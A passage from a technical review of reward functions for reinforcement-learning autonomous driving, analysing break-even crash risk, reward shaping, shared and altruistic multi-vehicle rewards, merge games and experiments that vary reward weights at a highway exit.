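where G is the total reward of a drive. One of the two rewards, by Isele and colleagues, was for getting through an intersection. It gave +1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. A successful left turn of about 20 m scored 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and standing still until the 20-second limit −1. The equation gives p = 0.835, so attempting the turn is worthwhile at any crash risk below 16.5%. To compare this with human driving, the researchers converted it into distance:

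kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

The first part is the number of completed trips per collision, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the collision. For the left turn, this gives 0.11 km per collision.

The stricter reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, came out at 1.02 km. (The paper prints a crash score of −515.71, which omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty. Including it gives about −2,342 and reproduces the published distance.) Knox and colleagues estimated that a drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives about 2,000 times that far per collision, by applying a 37-fold increase in risk to the age group's crash rate. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as those drivers would still score better by driving than by staying parked.

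The comparison is rough. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by road standards. They also had to assume several route lengths, and the two calculated distances come from drives of 20 m and 40 m through places where crashes are more likely than on an average kilometre of road. But the risk per attempt is unacceptable even without converting it to distance. At the break-even point, the car crashes in one of every six left turns under one reward, and in about one of every 26 drives of 40 m under the stricter one. These are the highest crash rates at which setting out is still worthwhile under those rewards, and training pushes the policy to do better. The calculation also leaves out discounting, although most of the studies trained with it. Discounting would not fix a reward that gives the car points from its first metre, because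 it shrinks a later crash penalty more than the points earned before the crash.

To give the ratio between weights a better basis, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. Dollar values already exist for some outcomes. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose, for illustration, that missing an exit costs $5 in time and fuel and an average collision costs $50,000. The break-even crash risk is then about 0.01%, or one crash in 10,000 attempts, far below the 8.2% that B = 10 and K = 100 allow.

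### Lane-change penalties as reward shaping

Knox and colleagues first check for reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good outcomes, in addition to rewarding the outcomes themselves. They advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers, including rewards for staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, and keeping away from other vehicles. A policy can collect the extra reward while doing worse at what the designer wanted. In the racing game, researchers penalised distance from the centre of the track, and then noted that the car missed the fastest line partly because it always tried to stay in the centre.

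They also count the lane-change penalty as shaping, and object that it discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian or another vehicle that is behaving unpredictably. The strength of this effect depends on the penalty's size. The penalty they had in mind, from a study by Huegle and colleagues, was 0.01 points, and driving faster by 1% of the desired speed offset it in one two-second step. A highway reward by Min, Kim and Huh subtracted 0.25 points for each lane change and added 0.5 for each overtaking. If a car pulled out, passed another and moved back in, the two lane-change penalties cancelled the overtaking bonus, though the car could still gain from the extra speed.

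The penalty can be justified when it stands for a real outcome, such as passenger comfort. Its weight should then match what passengers would give up to avoid a lane change. Few would miss their exit to avoid one, so c should be far smaller than B. A designer who instead raises c until the cars stop weaving has no such limit on its size, and may set it high enough to block necessary lane changes.

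Some kinds of shaping leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this holds if the extra reward for going from state s to state s′ has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any score the designer attaches to states and γ is the discount factor. Let Φ be minus the number of lanes between the car and its exit lane, and leave out discounting. A car two lanes away earns 1 point for each lane it moves towards the exit, loses 1 for each lane it moves away, and gets nothing for staying where it is, so dawdling doesn't pay. Φ has to be zero when the episode ends, which means that a car that misses its exit from two lanes away collects 2 points at that moment. This looks odd, but it means every drive from the same start receives the same total of 2, so the extra reward cannot change which drive is best. It only lets the car see the benefit of moving over sooner. The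 choice between exiting and missing the exit then rests entirely on the main reward.

Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used reward shaping. None of the eight kept the shaping separate from the main reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

### Beginners that refuse to drive

If the usual crash penalties are far too small, raising them is the obvious remedy. The main objection, which Knox and colleagues themselves discuss, is that a policy drives badly early in training, so with a heavy penalty it may learn, correctly, that standing still has a higher expected return than driving at its current skill. It then stands still and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

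By the break-even formula, with B = 10 and c = 1, a beginner that crashes in 30% of its attempts will keep trying only if K is below 20. When its crash rate falls to 5%, K can go up to 170, and at 0.9%, to about 990. Following the same logic, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it as the policy improves, until it reflects how bad a crash really is. The small early weight is then temporary shaping, and the final policy trains on the intended reward. They also suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, but they ran no experiments on either idea.

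Jaeger and colleagues kept the collision penalty permanently small so that a car early in training would not score worse for driving than for staying still. Their reward gives 100 points for a complete route, distributed at each step in proportion to the distance covered. Lesser faults such as speeding reduce this reward, and a collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point. Because the total is finite, a car can't score more by waiting at green lights. Arriving early doesn't add points either, so the researchers rely on the discount factor to encourage speed.

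Their experiments also show that rewards for position and heading, like a heavy crash penalty, can keep a car from driving. The Roach reward sums terms for speed, position and heading. When the researchers increased the batch size from 256 to 1,024 samples per update, training with Roach got stuck with the car standing still on many routes, because a stationary car still collects the reward for position and heading. Its driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with deductions for infractions, fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. With the route-based reward, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38.

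On paper, the route-based reward fails Knox and colleagues' test, because a crash halfway along the route scores 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car scores 0. It also appears to encourage reckless driving at a motorway exit. If a fifth of the route lies beyond the exit, taking it earns 20 points (B = 20). Missing it ends the run once the car strays more than 30 m from the route, but carries no penalty (c = 0). With a crash penalty of 1 (K = 1), the break-even crash risk is 20/21, or 95%. It is still 91% if a near miss halves the reward for the rest of the route.

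Yet one of the trained car's two most common faults was missing motorway exits. The weights cannot be the reason, because they barely penalise forcing a way in. The more likely cause is that the researchers showed the car its planned route only inside intersections. They did this to let the policy pick its own lanes, and found that it then sometimes took wrong turns. The break-even formula describes a policy that has learned to maximise its reward, so it doesn't apply to a car that doesn't know where its exit is.

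### The remaining checks

Knox and colleagues list eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward, while the last four are warnings. The examples in the table apply them to lane changing.

| Check | What to look for | Example from lane changing |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Payment for behaviour instead of outcomes | The same penalty for every lane change |
| Order of preference | A worse drive outscores a better one | Missing the exit outscores a safe late lane change |
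| Risk tolerance | A break-even crash risk that people would not accept | 8.2% for the sake of one exit |
| Learnable loopholes | A trained policy repeats unwanted behaviour that pays | Dawdling in the exit lane |
| Missing terms | An outcome that matters has no term | No cost for making a human driver brake |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | One penalty for collisions and another for repair costs |
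| Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until the policy looks right | Weights raised until the cars stop weaving |
| Incomplete description | Missing weights, discount factor, step length or ending conditions | A four-term reward with no published weights |

How much a discount factor reduces later rewards depends on the step length. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward one second away keeps 99% of its value if steps last a second, but only about 90% if they last a tenth of a second. Readers therefore need the step length to repeat this section's calculations for any given reward. Only one of the ten papers gave the full reward, the discount factor, the step length and the conditions that end an episode.

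All eight research groups that answered a question about their methods had designed their reward by trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, then changed its weights or terms until the trained policy satisfied them. Hou and Graf set their lane-changing rewards in the same way, as did Das and Won. Knox and colleagues point out that a reward tuned like this may suit only the algorithm, training time and traffic that the designer used. It also gives that algorithm an unfair advantage when it is compared with others on the same reward. They see no harm in tuning a separate shaping reward by trial and error, or in correcting the main reward when the designer changes their mind about what good driving is after seeing how a policy behaves.

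Their review covers rewards published up to 2020, and nobody seems to have repeated it for the driving rewards of 2025 and 2026. Recent work has instead produced general tools. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of possible behaviours matches a person's, which extends the order-of-preference check from one pair of drives to many. Language models now also do the trial and error by writing a reward, training a policy on it and revising the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on simulated robots and finds that later rounds mostly adjusted the coefficients of a weighted sum, much as human designers do. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural.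 Two simple scripts, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much.

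## Deciding whose interests each vehicle's reward includes

When several cars learn together, the designer must decide whose speed, exits and collisions count in each car's reward. Suppose a car gains speed by moving into a gap but makes the car behind it brake. If its reward includes only its own driving, the lost speed of the other car doesn't matter. A shared reward counts that loss too, so the manoeuvre may no longer be worthwhile.

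### From one car's reward to everyone's

Let rᵢ be car i's reward, a weighted sum of terms for its own speed, exit, collisions and lane changes. Designers have used rᵢ in five main ways.

| Whose interests count | Reward that car i receives | Problem in assigning credit |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | rᵢ | Forcing a way in looks good whenever the other car brakes in time |
| Its neighbourhood's | Average of r over car i and its close neighbours | Innocent neighbours share the blame, and effects farther away don't count |
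| Everyone's | Sum or average of r over all the agents | One car's contribution is hard to find in the total |
| A mix set by a cooperation parameter c | (1 − c) × rᵢ + c × r of the other car | The other car's luck affects the reward, more so as c rises |
| A mix set by an angle φ | rᵢ cos φ + (total r of the others) sin φ | The same, and it gets worse as the number of others grows |

Credit assignment means working out which agent's action earned a reward. Suppose 16 CAVs all receive the sum of their scores, and each car's score varies independently from step to step with a standard deviation of 1. The sum then has a standard deviation of 4, which makes it hard to detect a gain of 0.3 points from one car's lane change. The car needs about 16 times as much experience to detect that gain as it would with only its own score.

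Dong and colleagues gave all their CAVs one shared reward. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, compared that design with averaging rewards over each CAV's neighbourhood. They simulated a 520 m two-lane highway with one to six CAVs and as many human-driven vehicles. Their multi-agent actor-critic method trains one network both to choose actions (the actor) and to estimate the return (the critic). The reward weights were 200 for collisions, 4 for distance to the car in front, and 1 each for speed and comfort.

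The neighbourhood average gave higher and steadier returns at all three traffic densities, and its lead grew with the number of vehicles, as expected from the credit-assignment argument. The evidence is weak, though, because it consists only of learning curves from two training runs per setting. The researchers also reported no collision rates, so the higher returns don't show whether the cars became more aggressive or more cautious. The complete method did worse than the paper's abstract suggests. Its returns varied much less than those of a multi-agent Q-learning system, but its average return was higher only in light traffic (58.0 against 47.5). It was lower in medium traffic (44.7 against 51.6) and in dense traffic (32.6 against 48.5).

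Averaging also changes what the weights mean. In a neighbourhood of four cars, a crash by one of them costs all four 50 points, not 200. A car's own speed counts for a quarter of its reward there and for all of it on an empty stretch, so the same weights produce a more public-spirited car in heavier traffic. (The published formula also subtracts a comfort term that is already negative, and so awards a point for each lane change. This is probably a misprint, because the cars accelerated and braked more smoothly with the term than without it.)

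The angle φ in the last row comes from psychology, where social value orientation describes how much people care about others' outcomes relative to their own. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2022), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, used it to set the altruism of CAVs. At 0° a car is selfish, at 45° it values others' reward as much as its own, and at 90° it ignores its own. With only two cars, the angle and the cooperation parameter are interchangeable:

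c = sin φ / (sin φ + cos φ)

so 45° corresponds to c = 0.5 and about 23° to c = 0.3. With more cars the two can diverge, because the angle applies to the total of the others' rewards. At 45° among ten others, a car's own reward is one of eleven equal parts. Toghi and colleagues soften this by giving nearby vehicles more weight than distant ones.

They also use a second angle, θ, to divide a car's altruism between other CAVs, which they call cooperation, and human drivers, which they call sympathy:

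Rᵢ = rᵢ cos φ + (R_CAV sin θ + R_HDV cos θ) sin φ

With both angles at 45°, the car's own reward has a weight of 0.71 and the other two totals have weights of 0.5 each. Those two totals are separate because other CAVs can be expected to return a favour if they share the car's angles, but a human driver might not.

### Two cars and one gap

The effects of these choices are visible in a merge, where two cars approach the same gap and each must go or yield. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) put a human participant and an automated car in this situation. They started side by side at 5 m/s and had to end up in one lane. If the participant did not yield, the automated car either changed lanes faster or yielded and merged behind.

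For a simple version, suppose each car receives these rewards:

| | Other car yields | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | 1 | −H |
| This car yields | −0.2 | 0 |

H is the expected crash penalty when both go, or the penalty multiplied by the chance that they collide. Game theorists call this kind of contest chicken. The single-car break-even formula takes the crash risk as given, but here that risk depends on what the other driver does.

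Suppose both cars run the same policy and choose at the same moment, with nothing to tell them apart. If the other car goes with probability q, the expected rewards are

going: (1 − q) − qH

yielding: −0.2(1 − q)

If going paid better, training would make both cars go more often until it no longer did. The two expected rewards are equal when

q = 1.2 / (1.2 + H)

This is a Nash equilibrium, so neither car can do better by changing only its own policy. At H = 1, each car goes with probability 0.55, and both go 30% of the time. At H = 10, the probability is 0.11, and both wait 80% of the time. A designer who saw the first result might call the cars aggressive, raise the crash penalty and get the second.

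Now let each car receive (1 − c) times its own reward plus c times the other's. The same calculation gives

q = (1.2 − c) / (1.2 + H)

| Crash penalty H | Cooperation c | Probability of going | Both go | Both wait | One goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (selfish) | 0.55 | 30% | 21% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 (equal weight) | 0.32 | 10% | 46% | 43% |
| 1 | 1 (only the other car counts) | 0.09 | 1% | 83% | 17% |
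| 10 | 0 (selfish) | 0.11 | 1% | 80% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.5 (equal weight) | 0.06 | 0.4% | 88% | 12% |

The behavior in the rows with c = 0.5 also maximizes the two cars' combined reward if both must use the same random rule. Sharing the reward cuts clashes by two-thirds at H = 1 but more than doubles the standstills. At c = 1, each car gets more reward when the other goes first, so the two mostly wait for each other. In this game, altruism makes both cars more hesitant, much as a higher crash penalty does.

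No values of H and c work well, because the probability that exactly one car goes, 2q(1 − q), never exceeds 50%. Trying again after a standstill helps only partly. If two selfish cars at H = 10 repeated the same rule until at least one moved, they would need about five rounds on average, and both would go in 6% of encounters. At H = 1, they would need 1.3 rounds on average, and both would go in 38% of them.

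The cars have no way to tell who goes first. If both know that the car on the main road has priority, that car goes and the other yields every time. Cars that are on the main road half the time then average 0.5 points per encounter, whatever H is. Without such a rule, selfish cars average −0.09 at H = 1 and −0.18 at H = 10, and cars that share their reward equally average 0.02 and −0.16.

Cars can also settle who goes first by communicating. In *Towards Interactive and Learnable Cooperative Driving Automation* (2024), language models drive the cars, and a separate module resolves conflicts between the cars. Adding the module significantly raised the success rate at merges and intersections. It made little difference on an ordinary highway, where the cars seldom competed for the same space.

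### A narrow street and a cooperation parameter

In *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021) trained cars for an encounter with no priority rule. Two cars meet head-on in a residential street that parked cars have narrowed to one usable lane. Each can follow the lane at 8 m/s, pull over into a gap between parked cars, or stop. They cannot communicate. One car has to give way, as in a lane change, although the manoeuvre is different.

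Once the cars are within 80 m of each other, each receives at every step

[(1 − c) × own speed + c × other car's speed] / 10

with c between 0 and 0.5. A car also receives 8 points for getting through and loses 3 if time runs out. A collision costs it its speed in m/s, or 3 points if it is moving more slowly than that, so a slow collision costs no more than running out of time. Only the speed term is shared. Even the most cooperative car gets no direct reward when the other one makes it through.

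During training, the researchers drew a new cooperativeness value, c, for each car. The policy received the car's own c as an input, but not its opponent's. They tested six values of c for each car, 36 pairings in all, with 1,000 street layouts per pairing. At c = 0.3, the best policy got through 99.5% of the time whatever the other car's value was, though more cooperative cars took longer.

*High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, the project's web page, shows two cars at each end of the scale. With c = 0, they play chicken, each pressing on for as long as it can. With c = 0.5, they are extremely cautious and indecisive, which the page calls "equally inefficient". This matches the simple game, in which raising c replaces clashes with standstills.

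Yet the trained cars did far better than the game's limit of 50%, partly because they had many chances to respond to each other. Each car made a new decision at random intervals of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so one often moved first and the other could react. Killing and colleagues also tested two rule-based drivers. One pulled over when the oncoming car came within 90 m and succeeded in 89.1% of runs. The other calculated which gap it could reach and succeeded in 96.4%. Both failed mainly when the street was nearly symmetric, which gave the two cars the same options. The learned policy averaged 99.1% and could resolve these cases even when both cars ran identical copies of it with the same c. The researchers think it picked up small differences in how the other car moved. The random timing of decisions may also have helped.

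The researchers did not try to determine which car was to blame for the remaining failures, because credit assignment among several agents is an unsolved problem. When they paired policies from different training runs, the success rate stayed at 99.1%, but the gap between the best and worst pairings of c shrank from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. This hints that some failures occur because two copies of one policy have the same weaknesses in the same situations, whereas a different partner may compensate for them.

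### When selfish learning has a common goal

When cars learn together and each tries to maximize only its own return, learning may never settle, because one car's improvement can undo another's. An exception is a potential game, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a car's own return whenever that car alone changes its policy. Each car's improvement therefore raises the same potential, and learning can stop at a point where no car gains by changing its policy alone. A Markov potential game extends this idea from a single choice to a whole drive.

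Yan and Liu set out to build driving rewards with this property. They allow two kinds of term. One kind depends only on the car itself, such as a penalty for departing from 15 m/s or for accelerating hard. The other kind concerns a pair of cars and must be the same for both, such as a penalty for being close to a collision. The potential is then

sum of all the cars' own terms + sum of the pair terms, with each pair counted once

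The merge game fits this form. Each car gets 1 point for going, both lose 0.2 if both wait, and both lose H + 1 if both go. These terms add up to the rewards in the table above, and the potential is 1 if only one car goes, −0.2 if both wait and 1 − H if both go.

Adding up the rewards of all the cars counts every pair term twice, once for each car. For rewards of this form, switching from selfish rewards to one team reward therefore has the same effect as doubling every pair penalty. A collision weight of 10 in a selfish design acts like a weight of 5 in a team design, at least for collisions between two trained cars. Copying weights from one kind of study into the other can therefore make the cars bolder or more timid than intended.

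In the merge game, the potential is highest when one car goes and the other yields, but it doesn't determine which car goes first. Two cars that run the same policy on the same inputs can't reliably split these roles. They maximize the expected potential by each going with probability 1.2/(1.2 + H), which is the selfish equilibrium again, so they still sometimes clash. Yan and Liu also trained one network for all nine of their cars, but they added inputs for whether the car is on the ramp and an index that identifies each car. With these inputs, a single network can learn to make the ramp car wait.

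The mathematical guarantee assumes that when one car changes its policy, the other cars' movements stay the same. This would hold if each car took account only of its own position and speed, but in the experiment every car observes the vehicles ahead and behind and responds to them. When a car cuts in, the car behind it brakes and loses speed reward. That lowers the potential but not the first car's return, so the two no longer change by the same amount, as the guarantee requires. Yan and Liu trained the network directly on the potential, which makes the training objective a team objective with the pair penalties at half strength.

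The results suggest that such a policy depends heavily on how the other cars drive. Among copies of itself, the merging car averaged 11.0 m/s, and its closest distance to another car averaged 41 m. Among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, it drove at about half that speed and the distance fell to 14 m. Among cars that held their speed regardless, it averaged 1.8 m/s, and these were the only cars it collided with. In recorded freeway traffic, it was a little slower than the human drivers it replaced (7.1 m/s against 7.9) and kept slightly more distance (11.5 m against 9.5 m). Yan and Liu did not train the same cars with purely selfish or fully shared rewards, so their figures don't show how much the potential contributed.

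### Selfish cars on a ring road

*Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* tested whether CAVs that pursue their own speed can still improve traffic for everyone. Each CAV's reward was its own speed minus a lane-change penalty, with no term for the speed of other vehicles. The researchers simulated a three-lane ring road 1 km long at four traffic densities, with CAVs making up 25%, 50% or 75% of the vehicles. For comparison, they let SUMO's standard lane-changing model control the CAVs.

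The trained CAVs changed lanes less often than under the standard model. In a typical run, they gathered in the left and middle lanes and formed lines, while the human-driven vehicles changed lanes more often and moved to the right. Because the two kinds of vehicle interfered with each other less, the road's maximum flow rose by 90 vehicles per hour per lane with 25% CAVs, 130 with 50% and 98 with 75%.

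Human drivers seem to have gained more than the CAVs. The researchers fitted the simulated speeds with a theoretical model in which the two groups bargain over road space. In the best fit, human drivers got 65% of the spare space that the sorting created. This is a model estimate, not a direct measure of time saved, but it agrees with the speeds. Human drivers' average speed was never more than about 1% below the comparison, while the CAVs' was up to 4% below it in some settings. The researchers treated losses of up to 4% as negligible when they concluded that both groups benefit.

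Several assumptions helped the selfish cars to cooperate. CAVs left a gap of 1 second behind each other and 1.25 seconds behind a human-driven vehicle, while human drivers always left 1.5 seconds, so lines of CAVs saved space by design. All the CAVs used one network, as if they came from a single company. The researchers included the lane-change penalty partly to reflect the effect of lane changes on surrounding traffic, so the reward wasn't purely selfish. The ring road had no exits, so no car needed a gap that another had a reason to close. The study shows that selfish rewards need not lead to bad traffic when the cars compete only for speed. It doesn't test merging, where the two-car game predicts that selfish rewards will cause problems.

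### Whether altruism cures aggression

Toghi and colleagues studied vehicles merging from a ramp into a line of CAVs and human-driven vehicles, where the CAVs can open a space if some slow down and others speed up. They compared selfish CAVs with altruistic ones and concluded that altruism improves safety, traffic flow and the number of successful merges. They also found that the best angle lies between complete selfishness and complete altruism. The two-car game gives one reason to expect this, because cars rewarded only for others' outcomes wait for each other.

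However, they designed the merges so that no CAV could make room alone, and they excluded cases in which the ramp vehicle could merge easily whatever the CAVs did. This is sensible for studying cooperation, but the benefit therefore applies to difficult merges, not to typical freeway driving.

Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, varied how aggressively the human-driven vehicles behaved. Aggressive drivers kept a gap of 0.5 seconds and ignored the braking that their lane changes forced on others, while conservative drivers kept a gap of 3 seconds. The more aggressive the human drivers were, the more the autonomous vehicles' altruism improved safety and distance travelled. The autonomous vehicles' safety came partly from a filter separate from the reward, which replaced any action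 it judged likely to cause an imminent crash.

The vehicle on the ramp gains most clearly from this arrangement. The delay falls mainly on the CAV that slows down to open the gap and on the people behind it. Valiente and colleagues describe this CAV as guiding aggressive human drivers, but to the driver behind, it is holding up the lane. They measure efficiency by the average distance vehicles travel, which can rise even if the drivers behind the CAV lose time. A fairer test would report the delay separately for the ramp vehicle, the CAVs and the human drivers behind them.

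Selfish drivers can also exploit a car that gives weight to others' interests. Take two cars with H = 1, one of which uses the equal-weight rule and goes 32% of the time. A selfish driver who knows this averages 0.36 by going and −0.14 by yielding, so he always goes. The cooperative car then averages −0.32, and the two clash 32% of the time, which is three times the rate for two cooperative cars and slightly more than the rate for two selfish ones. If the cooperative car recognises such a driver in time, it can avoid the clash by yielding, but then the selfish driver gets the gap every time.

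Valiente and colleagues warn that people could exploit overly cautious automated cars, but their simulated drivers follow fixed models, so they can't learn to cut in more often when CAVs keep letting them in. Toghi and colleagues' simulated drivers can't learn this either. Both groups also gave all the CAVs in a simulation the same angle, so they never mixed selfish CAVs with altruistic ones. Killing and colleagues did pair cars with different values of c, and the less cooperative a car was, the sooner it got through.

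## What happened when researchers changed the weights

Many studies publish only their final weights. *A Cooperative Merging Method for Mixed Traffic* (2026) reports weights chosen after several rounds of training and adjustment: 2 for merging, 1 for speed, 0.8 for a collision and 0.6 for each time step that passes. Going by the weights alone, a collision is penalized as much as about 1.3 time steps of delay. To learn how a weight affects driving, researchers have to change it, train again and compare the results.

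In *Multi-Agent Decision-Making Modes in Uncertain Interactive Traffic Scenarios*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) chose one set of reward weights to produce aggressive driving at a highway exit and another to produce conservative driving. Their study partly tests the prediction that Dong and colleagues left untested in 2020.

### Four driving modes at a highway exit

The simulated road is 500 m long and has three lanes, with exits at 150 m and 350 m. Each episode has 15 CAVs and 45 HDVs. The CAVs choose their acceleration as well as their lane, so they can tailgate or brake hard. The vehicles in Dong and colleagues' study could not choose to do either. The CAVs earn their task reward at the second exit. Ten of the HDVs start in the middle lane and depend on the CAVs to leave them room to move right, which they do whenever the next lane has 10 m of clear road. They leave at the second exit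 if they have reached the right-hand lane by then, and otherwise drive on.

Each of the reward's four terms has a part that adds points and a part that subtracts them. Time to collision, in the last row, is the time until two cars would touch if both kept their current speeds.

| Term | Adds points for | Subtracts points for | Conservative weight | Aggressive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Each CAV or exit-bound HDV leaving at the second exit (300) | A collision (60,000) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
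| Efficiency | Speed, up to the limit | Speeding or driving too slowly | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Comfort | Each vehicle accelerating or braking gently (20) | Each vehicle braking harder than 4.5 m/s² (2,000), and lane changes | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Safety | A long time to collision | A short time to collision (20 at one second) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

A second pair of weights divides the emphasis between adding and subtracting:

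R = Σ kᵢ · (k_reward · rewardᵢ − k_penalty · penaltyᵢ)

Here kᵢ is the weight of term i from the table. In the reward-leaning modes, k_reward is 0.6 and k_penalty is 0.4. In the penalty-leaning modes, k_reward is 0.4 and k_penalty is 0.6. Combining the two choices gives four modes. Gao and colleagues also cut the exit reward to 55% and the speed reward to 47% in any time step with a collision, so that changing the weights would not dilute the penalty for crashing.

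The researchers trained every mode with two algorithms, GQN and MDGQN. GQN is the kind of graph-based Q-learning that Dong and colleagues used. Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of actions because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is often too high. MDGQN reduces this error by choosing the next action with one network and estimating its value with another. It also adds up three steps of actual reward before using an estimate for the rest.

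| Mode | Algorithm | Collisions per CAV | Implied number of collisions | Hard braking per episode | CAVs leaving at the exit | Exit-bound HDVs leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, reward-leaning | GQN | 0.0133 | 6 | 3.6 | 100% | 93.0% |
| | MDGQN | 0.0022 | 1 | 2.5 | 100% | 93.7% |
| Aggressive, penalty-leaning | GQN | 0.0111 | 5 | 3.1 | 99.1% | 76.3% |
| | MDGQN | 0.0067 | 3 | 1.9 | 100% | 81.3% |
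| Conservative, reward-leaning | GQN | 0.0111 | 5 | 2.5 | 100% | 85.7% |
| | MDGQN | 0.0045 | 2 | 2.3 | 100% | 83.0% |
| Conservative, penalty-leaning | GQN | 0.0045 | 2 | 1.7 | 98.7% | 60.7% |
| | MDGQN | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 99.6% | 71.7% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the aggressive modes drive faster, collide more, brake hard more often and get more vehicles to the exit. They say the aggressive, reward-leaning mode has the most collisions, which is true with GQN but not with MDGQN, the algorithm they consider better. With MDGQN, that mode had a collision rate of 0.0022, compared with 0.0067 for the aggressive, penalty-leaning mode and 0.0045 for the conservative, reward-leaning mode.

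The fourth column of the table is inferred. The paper doesn't give the number of test episodes, but every collision rate is close to a whole number divided by 450, which fits 30 episodes with 15 CAVs each. The braking and exit figures also fit 30 episodes. If so, each algorithm had between zero and six collisions in each mode, and a couple of chance collisions could change the order. Gao and colleagues also don't report repeat training runs, so the same weights might rank differently if trained again. Across the four modes, GQN had 18 collisions and MDGQN had six. Across both algorithms, the aggressive modes had 15 and the conservative modes had nine. On these small numbers, the choice of algorithm made at least as much difference as the choice of driving style.

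The figures for exit-bound HDVs are more reliable because each covers about 300 vehicles. In every comparison, with both algorithms, aggressive weights raised the share that exited by 7 to 16 percentage points, and leaning towards rewards raised it by 11 to 25. The pattern follows the exit reward's effective weight, which is the task weight multiplied by the reward share. This is 0.08 for the conservative, penalty-leaning mode, 0.10 for the aggressive, penalty-leaning one, 0.12 for the conservative, reward-leaning one and 0.15 for the aggressive, reward-leaning one. Exit rates rise in that order with both GQN and MDGQN, whereas ranking the modes by their speed weights would give a different order.

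Hard braking became less frequent with GQN as the weight on the braking penalty rose. But with MDGQN it was about equally frequent in the two penalty-leaning modes, at 1.87 and 1.90 cases per episode, even though the penalty's weight was two-thirds higher in the conservative mode.

Leaning towards penalties also slowed training. With MDGQN, the aggressive, reward-leaning mode settled by about episode 80, while the penalty-leaning mode took until about episode 160. Gao and colleagues also trained GQN with their own reward and with Dong and colleagues' four-term sum. After 200 episodes, their conservative, penalty-leaning reward averaged 0.99 on a scale from its lowest to its highest value, and Dong and colleagues' reward averaged 0.74. Because each reward has its own scale, the comparison is evidence of steadier training but little evidence of which vehicles drove better.

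### What made the conservative vehicles cautious

The conservative weights punish crashes less in absolute terms than the aggressive ones do, although their labels suggest the opposite. The 60,000-point crash penalty belongs to the task term, which has a weight of 0.20 in the conservative modes and 0.25 in the aggressive ones.

The exit reward is in the same term as the crash penalty, so switching between conservative and aggressive weights doesn't change their relative size. Only the split between rewards and penalties does. If a vehicle receives its 300 points for exiting only once, the penalty for one crash cancels the reward from 133 exits in the reward-leaning modes and 300 in the penalty-leaning ones. Counting nothing else, attempting an exit breaks even at a collision probability of about 0.7% in the reward-leaning modes and 0.3% in the penalty-leaning ones. The crash penalty is 29%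 smaller relative to the speed reward in the aggressive modes than in the conservative ones.

The caution may come instead from the safety term, which penalises a short time to collision, and the comfort term, which penalises hard braking. Both have larger weights in the conservative modes. The comfort term could well have the stronger effect, because before weighting it deducts 2,000 points when one vehicle brakes hard, while the safety term deducts 20 for a time to collision of one second. The braking penalty covers every vehicle on the road, so a CAV loses points if it cuts in and makes a human driver brake sharply.

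An appendix to the paper contains a better test than the four main modes. Gao and colleagues tried two settings there, both with the reward-leaning split. The first had weights of 0.6 for safety, 0.2 for comfort, and 0.1 each for task and efficiency. The second had weights of 0.4 each for task and efficiency, 0.15 for safety, and 0.05 for comfort.

The headings in the appendix table describe rates, but many of the entries are above 1 and make sense only as averages per episode. In three of the four settings, the table also lists 15 exit-bound HDVs leaving at the exit, but the simulation contains only ten exit-bound HDVs and 15 CAVs, so the last two columns are probably swapped. For a safety weight of 0.6, the table as printed shows 3.7 CAVs per episode reaching the exit. Swapping the columns changes this to 11.0 of the 15 CAVs, along with 3.7 exit-bound HDVs.

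Only the ratios between weights matter, so rescaling can give both extreme settings the same task and efficiency weights as the conservative modes, 0.2 each. They then differ from the conservative, reward-leaning mode only in their comfort and safety weights. Where the middle row has two figures, they are for GQN and MDGQN, in that order.

| Comfort weight | Safety weight | Collisions per episode | Hard braking per episode | CAVs leaving, of 15 | Exit-bound HDVs leaving, of 10 |
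|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.075 | 1.37 | 7.8 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.17 and 0.07 | 2.5 and 2.3 | 15.0 | 8.6 and 8.3 |
| 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 3.7 |

The crash penalty has the same weight relative to exits and speed in all three rows, yet the number of collisions over 30 episodes ranges from one to 41. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck in testing, although with one policy per setting it could partly be luck in training. It suggests that the caution comes from the comfort and safety terms, which apply before a crash. This fits the argument of Abouelazm and colleagues that a penalty at the moment of impact does little to discourage a risky approach.

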